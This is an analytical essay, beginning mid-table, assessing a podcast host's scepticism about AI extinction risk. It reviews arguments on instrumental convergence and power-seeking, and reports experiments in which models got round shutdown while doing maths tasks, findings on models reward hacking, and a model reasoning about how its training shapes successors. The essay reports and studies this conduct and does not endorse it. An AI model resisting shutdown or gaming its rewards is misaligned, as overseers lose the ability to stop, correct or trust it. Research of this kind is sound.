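| The system can shut down in three different ways, and all six outcomes are equally likely to be the favourite | 50% |
| Staying on leads to B, C or D by chance, and the system can't choose | 50% |

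The second row represents a system trained to stop when asked. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad compares such a system to his dog, which on walks would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. A system could likewise prefer to finish its task until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The third row shows that the answer depends on how finely one divides the outcomes, a standard complaint about assigning equal probabilities when one doesn't know how likely each outcome is.

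For the last row, we must also assume that the system's liking for each outcome varies independently and symmetrically around the same average. The average of three such likings is then as likely to be below its liking for A as above it. Staying on has an advantage in the first row only because the system can choose the best of three outcomes.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general version of the result in the first row in 2021. Any four different rewards can be assigned to A, B, C and D in 24 orders. The highest reward falls on B, C or D in 18 of these and on A in six. More generally, if the futures open to an agent after one choice include a relabelled copy of those open after another, at least as many reassignments of the rewards favour the first choice as the second.

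The theorem is correct, but reassigning rewards on paper doesn't show which rewards an actual system has learned. Thorstad also objects to the word "power", which in this theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals. An agent that wants to save the whales would seek power in that sense too.

He adds that a means can be useful without anyone pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The extinction argument therefore requires not just that power is useful, but that machines would seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently and have no competing goal strong enough to stop them. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises the prior question of what it takes for a step to "promote" a goal. If it means raising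 the goal's chances, one still has to specify what the comparison is with.

### Gallow's random agent

Gallow starts from assumptions that are generous to the argument. He imagines a perfectly rational superintelligence called Sia, draws her desires at random and asks what she would probably do. In a single choice between two acts, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other, however someone designs the choice.

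When decisions have more options or several stages, Gallow does find three biases. Sia favours acts with more predictable results, though sometimes only slightly. In one example with three acts, she chooses the most predictable 38% of the time and the least predictable 29%. In many decisions she also tends to keep her present desires, which supports part of Bostrom's thesis. Finally, she prefers choices that leave her more options later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

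Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to distinguish the third bias, towards having more choices, from self-preservation. At each turn Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Suppose the game lasts at most three turns. She then has four plans (stop at once, or pull the trigger one, two or three times), and only one starts with the safe option. An agent drawn to having more choices would probably start by pulling the trigger, even though pulling it all three times leaves only a 58% chance of survival.

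The weak point in Gallow's argument is the random draw of Sia's desires, which treats a desire for a world in which Sia shuts down at 4.17 on a Tuesday as no stranger than a desire to cure malaria. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that the goals people actually give to machines tend to need time and materials. If a goal takes a certain period of continued operation, such as a year, an earlier shutdown makes success less likely, so the machine has a reason to avoid it, whatever is true of goals in general.

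This supports a limited form of instrumental convergence. In Gallow's own example of a machine fetching milk, hoarding resources would only delay the milk. A machine may also have a stronger goal of obeying its owner. But people are building AI agents to do longer and longer tasks, so the reason identified in *The Veto Variable* should apply to more of them over time.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires. They argue that a rational agent doesn't break any rule about taking the means to its ends by abandoning a goal. Before the change, it can do everything the goal requires. Afterwards, it no longer has the goal, so it isn't failing at anything it wants.

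An objector in a LessWrong discussion of *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* uses a slightly simplified example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. According to the paper, she isn't irrational if she doesn't press it. The objector replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows she must keep the goal to get one.

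Other commenters trace the disagreement to how an agent scores the future. Take a machine that makes ten paperclips a day for two days. If it judges both days by its current goal, keeping that goal scores 20 and switching to cakes after the first day scores only 10, so it keeps the goal. If it judges each day by the goal it has that day, switching doesn't lower its score, and it might score even higher by adopting a trivially easy goal.

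The objectors seem right about the first kind of machine, which is also the kind most people in AI safety have in mind. Miles's parent judges the pill the same way. Southan insisted that his paper disputes only the claim that instrumental rationality alone requires an agent to keep its goals. He found it plausible that real AI systems will have preferences that lead them to protect themselves. Whether they do is then a question about training, as it was for orthogonality.

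### Shutdown experiments

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad discusses the largest test of shutdown resistance. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% or less for the two OpenAI models but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later found that clearer instructions on how to shut down removed the behaviour altogether in three leading models.

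These models behaved rather like Leahy's robot, continuing an assigned task instead of allowing a shutdown. But a sentence or two of instruction usually changed this, which suggests that the resistance came more from a mistake about what the user wanted than from a drive to survive. No model in the experiment could have done serious harm by carrying on, and the three that resisted most are now more than a year old. A model that defended the same goal across unrelated tasks, and kept it when developers tried to train it away, would be much stronger evidence against Scarfe's doubt.

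## The demand for evidence, and whether his position changed after 2023

Scarfe also argues that even if a superintelligence with dangerous goals is possible, people who expect it to kill everybody should be able to explain how it would do so and have some evidence that this is likely. He argued this most directly in the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and calls to halt AI development were in the news.

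### The moratorium episode

In March 2023 more than 1,500 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on advanced AI. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. In *Time* magazine, he called on governments to halt all large training runs and shut down the major clusters of AI chips, worldwide and indefinitely.

The podcast responded on 1 April with a 27-minute episode. The notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *#111* (2023) list four counterarguments to Yudkowsky, but only as headings: "Hard limits on AGI", "Dismissing AI extinction risk", "Collective action problem" and "Misplaced focus on AI threats". The notes are unsigned and include no reasoning, so the meaning of the headings is partly guesswork.

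"Hard limits" is presumably the claim that intelligence has a ceiling, which counts against extinction only if the ceiling is low. "Dismissing AI extinction risk" is a conclusion and needs an argument. A collective action problem usually means that no country or company will stop unless its rivals do. That is a good reason to doubt that a moratorium would hold, but it doesn't make AI safer, and it should alarm someone who already fears extinction. The last heading probably reflects a statement by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, which the notes cite. They thought the open letter drew attention away from harm that AI systems were already doing. Even if they were right, extinction could still be a serious risk.

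So only the first heading points to a reason to think extinction is unlikely. According to the rest of the description, which is milder than the headings, the risks of AGI "cannot be ignored" and a balanced approach is needed. The episode is therefore mainly a case against Yudkowsky's policy.

### The Munk debate commentary

At a debate in Toronto in June 2023, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that AI poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that it doesn't. On 2 July Scarfe went through the debate with David Foster, who wrote the textbook *Generative Deep Learning*.

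MLST's published summary of their conversation is unsigned and mostly treats the two men as a pair, so it is good evidence of their shared position but weaker evidence of exactly what Scarfe said.

Tegmark had said that AI has an unparalleled "blast radius". Scarfe and Foster replied that he had given no credible mechanism by which AI would lead to extinction, and Foster added that nobody can conclude from speculation alone that AI is a threat. They objected similarly to Bengio's suggestion that machines would develop a desire for self-preservation, because they saw no evidence that the systems of 2023 were developing any desires, let alone dangerous ones.

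They also criticised LeCun, although he was on the sceptical side. They agreed with him that AI was still narrow and far from human-level intelligence, but thought he had been too vague about what current systems couldn't do and why people shouldn't fear that superintelligence would arrive soon. According to the summary, Scarfe himself argued that without such details the discussion had descended into "philosophy". This counts in his favour, because he was asking a sceptic for evidence too.

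The pair were less critical of Mitchell than of LeCun. They strongly agreed with her that stories about malevolent or misguided superintelligence are speculation, unsupported by AI as it exists. But that claim is also about present systems, and it doesn't answer the question they had just asked LeCun, which was why later systems would be safe.

Their verdict, that no speaker had made a credible case that "today's AI" poses an existential threat, has the same weakness. The extinction argument is mainly about systems that companies are trying to build, so a person can accept the verdict and still be worried. Scarfe and Foster even seemed to accept that machines would one day become more intelligent than people, leaving open only how and when. That is most of link 1, and it is hard to reconcile with "Hard limits on AGI" from three months earlier.

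Scarfe was willing to consider disaster scenarios, but he seems to have objected to treating them as forecasts. In May he and Foster had ended a two-and-a-half-hour conversation about generative AI with a thought experiment. According to Machine Learning Street Talk, it involved an AI that predicts what people will do and creates short-lived capabilities that "could lead to doom".

### Does the argument need a mechanism?

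Believers do offer mechanisms, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack on power grids, and a sceptic can explain how people would stop each one. One reply, from Connor Leahy's episode of April 2023, is that however many scenarios the sceptic answers, there may be others that neither side has thought of, especially if the AI is smarter than both of them.

Leahy has a point, because refuting a list of disasters doesn't prove that the list was complete. But the same reasoning would protect almost any prediction of catastrophe from criticism. Proponents often answer that a beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. The beginner can reasonably expect this because there is a huge record of games between weak and strong players, but there is no such record for humanity and superintelligence.

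A better approach is to test the parts that many scenarios share. Most require a system that can deceive its overseers, or that will keep pursuing a task when they want it to stop. Researchers can look for both without knowing how a scenario would end, and since 2023 they have found early signs. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, some models got around a shutdown, though clearer instructions usually prevented this. In May 2026, Scarfe's conversation with Beth Barnes and David Rein of METR began with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating at its task. According to Machine Learning Street Talk, current models can explain in a chat why a behaviour is unwanted and then do it anyway when they work as agents. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that one model, GLM-5.3, occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future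 models.

None of this shows a general drive to survive, so Bengio's claim remains unproven. But it is no longer fair to say there is "no evidence", as it was in July 2023.

### Waiting for proof

The other common reply is that by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late to act. The notes to MLST's *Sayash Kapoor*, an interview from a machine-learning conference in 2024, include this argument and add that existential risks are always somewhat speculative. They also include the counterargument that governments have to set priorities, and don't worry much about alien invasions.

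The alien comparison is a little unfair, since people are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on building AI. But it does show that "it may be too late" isn't enough by itself, because people could say it about any imaginable disaster.

The strength of the reply depends on how fast AI improves. If it improves slowly, there should be failures serious enough to convince people and small enough to survive, so waiting for evidence is reasonable. If capability jumps within months, the first convincing failure could be too large to survive. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, which makes waiting riskier than it looked in 2023 but is far from establishing such a jump. Scarfe's demand for evidence therefore relies on his doubt about rapid self-improvement, and someone who doesn't share that doubt has less reason to accept the demand.

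How much evidence to demand depends on what it is supposed to justify. The Munk summary requires "extraordinary evidence" before governments restrict research. That standard is reasonable for Yudkowsky's worldwide shutdown, which would be enormously expensive if he turned out to be wrong, but much too high for testing models before release, which costs little.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

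Scarfe and Foster complained that the Munk speakers had discussed possibilities rather than probabilities grounded in evidence. Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks nobody has such probabilities. He and Arvind Narayanan argue this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the essay on which the interview was based. One way to estimate a risk is to count how often similar things have happened, as insurers do with car crashes, but there are no past cases of AI causing an extinction. Another is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids, but there is no such theory of superintelligence. That leaves personal judgement, which can look more precise than it is when expressed as a number.

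Forecasters of ordinary events can build up a track record, but forecasts of an AI catastrophe are hard to test this way. Suppose Ann gives AI a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and Bob gives it 10%. If there is no catastrophe by then, Ann will have given that outcome a 99% chance and Bob 90%. The result favours Ann by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, so it is almost no help in deciding which of them to trust. If there is a catastrophe, the result favours Bob by 10 to 1, but it comes too late to be much use.

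This is a strong objection to anyone who treats a P(doom) as a measurement. It applies equally to a sceptic who says the chance is one in ten thousand. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units. The measure is worth buying if the chance is above 0.2%. If reasonable people's estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, a government can't use them to decide whether to buy it.

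Assuming a worse catastrophe doesn't fix the calculation. If the catastrophe would do a million units of damage, the measure is worth taking at a chance of 0.0002%, and by that standard precautions against the aliens may be justified too. Kapoor's point is a good reason to argue about mechanisms, test results and the cost of precautions instead of P(doom), but not a reason to think that the risk is small.

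### Is AI still narrow?

In July 2023 Scarfe and Foster relied on the premise that language models were "narrow in scope". They said general human-level AI still lacked several components, including a body, emotions and common sense.

Chollet's ARC puzzles are a fair test of part of this, because Scarfe has followed them for years. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles are meant to be new to the solver, so memorised answers shouldn't help. When Scarfe interviewed Mitchell in September 2023, he said that a recent method using GPT-4 had scored around 60% on the original set. Machine Learning Street Talk later published a correction saying that the method used an older model and scored about 10%, so Scarfe had misremembered in a way that hurt his own case.

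Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the harder second set, ARC-AGI-2, on MLST on 24 March 2025, when AI systems scored close to zero on it. By 27 September the podcast had hosted Jeremy Berman, whose system had reached a new top score of 29.4%, according to the episode list of Machine Learning Street Talk. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize result that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The systems ran under different conditions, so the three scores don't form an exact trend, but those differences don't explain a rise from near zero to 95.8% in twenty months.

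ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to the dispute over agency because, as Budd and Scarfe explain, Chollet designed it to test exploration, goal-setting and interactive planning, which he considers "beyond fluid intelligence". In the same post, Mowshowitz cites ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, which were 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

"Narrow" is therefore out of date as a general description of AI. The scores don't measure whether a model has common sense in a kitchen, and they aren't evidence that it could defeat humanity. Puzzles also have clear right answers, which makes them easier to train for than politics or war. But a sceptic now has to say which missing ability would keep people safe, and why it will stay missing. Scarfe and Foster asked LeCun for much the same explanation.

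### The guests after 2023

The programme's guest list in 2025 and 2026, taken alone, might give the impression that Scarfe had become more worried. Bengio discussed "Designing out Agency for Safe AI" in January 2025, and Leahy returned in March with Gabriel Alfour. In June, Daniel Kokotajlo, known for forecasting very rapid AI progress, appeared with Gary Marcus and Dan Hendrycks in an episode about "red lines" on the way to AGI. Hendrycks returned in August to discuss superintelligence strategy. Guests in 2026 included METR, Apollo Research, and Kokotajlo again, this time with Thomas Larsen.

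The podcast also continued to feature sceptics. In November 2024, eleven days before Nora Belrose's criticism of counting arguments came out, Chollet said on the podcast that intelligence is only a tool for turning information into useful models and isn't dangerous in itself. In a January 2025 interview with Scarfe, Jürgen Schmidhuber dismissed the fear of conflict, arguing that superintelligent AI scientists would be fascinated by their own origins and would want to protect life. Judging by the episode's title, Karl Friston argued in September 2025 that intelligence can't get too large. Adam Becker was the guest in August 2026, in an episode titled "Every Exponential Ends — Silicon Valley Forgot".

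Even Belrose's views partly support both sides. She rejects the standard story in which an advanced AI pursues dangerous goals of its own, but Machine Learning Street Talk also reports that she thinks complex AI systems could behave in unpredictable and possibly dangerous ways that simple analysis would miss.

MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) runs for more than four hours and is the longest treatment of extinction among these episodes. Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI would acquire goals that diverge from human values. Wolfram accepted the risks but questioned whether such systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. They spent about 22 minutes on changing AI goals and extinction. Scarfe has raised a question similar to Wolfram's, but the episode's description doesn't include his opinion.

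The schedule could have explanations other than a change in Scarfe's views. Leahy had been appearing on the programme since 2020, and in 2021 he sat on the panel that interviewed the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins. Bengio's earlier appearance, in February 2022, was about a machine-learning method called GFlowNets, so Bengio's own interests had changed. Scarfe's work had changed too. He was innovation chief at a company called XRAI Glass in April 2023, and by March 2024 he was working on the podcast full-time and asking listeners for money. A full-time host needs more guests, and by 2025 many prominent people in AI wanted to talk about risk.

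### His own words

The January 2026 essay Scarfe wrote with Jeremy Budd is the best evidence of his views after 2023, because it was published under his name. It is about creativity, but it overlaps with the Munk commentary in several places.

| Question | Munk commentary, July 2023 | Budd and Scarfe, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does AI lack? | A body, emotions and common sense, among other things | Structured understanding of how ideas developed |
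| Will machines have goals? | No evidence of desires in current systems | AI "need not be agentic" |
| Can machines surpass people? | Yes; the question is how and when | Possibly, in some domains, if they gain real understanding |
| Whose forecasts go too far? | People who predict extinction | People who predict rapid economic transformation |

The development of Scarfe's thinking about creativity is well documented. In the foreword, he and Budd recall that they began with very different ideas about it, and describe a "breakthrough" in August 2025, when they read a paper by Kenneth Stanley and colleagues about how neural networks represent images. On their reading, Stanley's earlier book had explained creativity purely through agency. The paper persuaded them that how a system builds up its knowledge explains creativity more deeply. They conclude that creativity doesn't require intent, and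 that it may not matter whether a theorem-proving program cares about the theorem. The essay also leaves open whether contact with the physical world is necessary, whereas the 2023 summary listed a body among the missing parts.

This makes the essay less dismissive of future machines than the commentary was. Scarfe and Budd expressly don't rule out AI systems with genuine understanding. But they doubt that raw intelligence could replace understanding, and write that a superintelligence without domain knowledge would be like a million monkeys at typewriters, only faster. That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the systems people worry about would have absorbed a lot of domain knowledge, even if Scarfe would deny that they understood it.

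His view of machine goals has hardly changed. "Need not be agentic" is a claim about what is possible, and Bengio could agree with it, since trying to build AI without agency makes sense only if AI can work without it. They may still disagree about whether anyone needs to try. The claim is a weak argument against extinction while companies are deliberately building agents.

Scarfe also still demands evidence, now for claims about AI and jobs. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and pointed out that top engineers now delegate nearly all their coding to it. Scarfe and Budd reply that this delegation works because top engineers know what to ask for and what to throw away. They call the mistake of crediting the machine with the expert's judgement the "supervisor illusion". The warning is reasonable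 for demonstrations by experts, but expert judgement explains less of the results as agents work for longer without anybody checking them.

The record doesn't show whether Scarfe changed his mind about extinction. The essay shows that his thinking about creativity developed and that he remained suspicious of bold forecasts. A listener might hear a softer tone in the interviews with METR and Apollo, but a host can ask careful questions about a risk without having raised his estimate of it. The Munk summary gives no P(doom) to compare with a later one. The nearest thing to a later verdict is the unsigned "quite extreme" disclaimer on the Leahy footage of April 2024. Keith Duggar debated Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, in October 2024, but Duggar was speaking only for himself.
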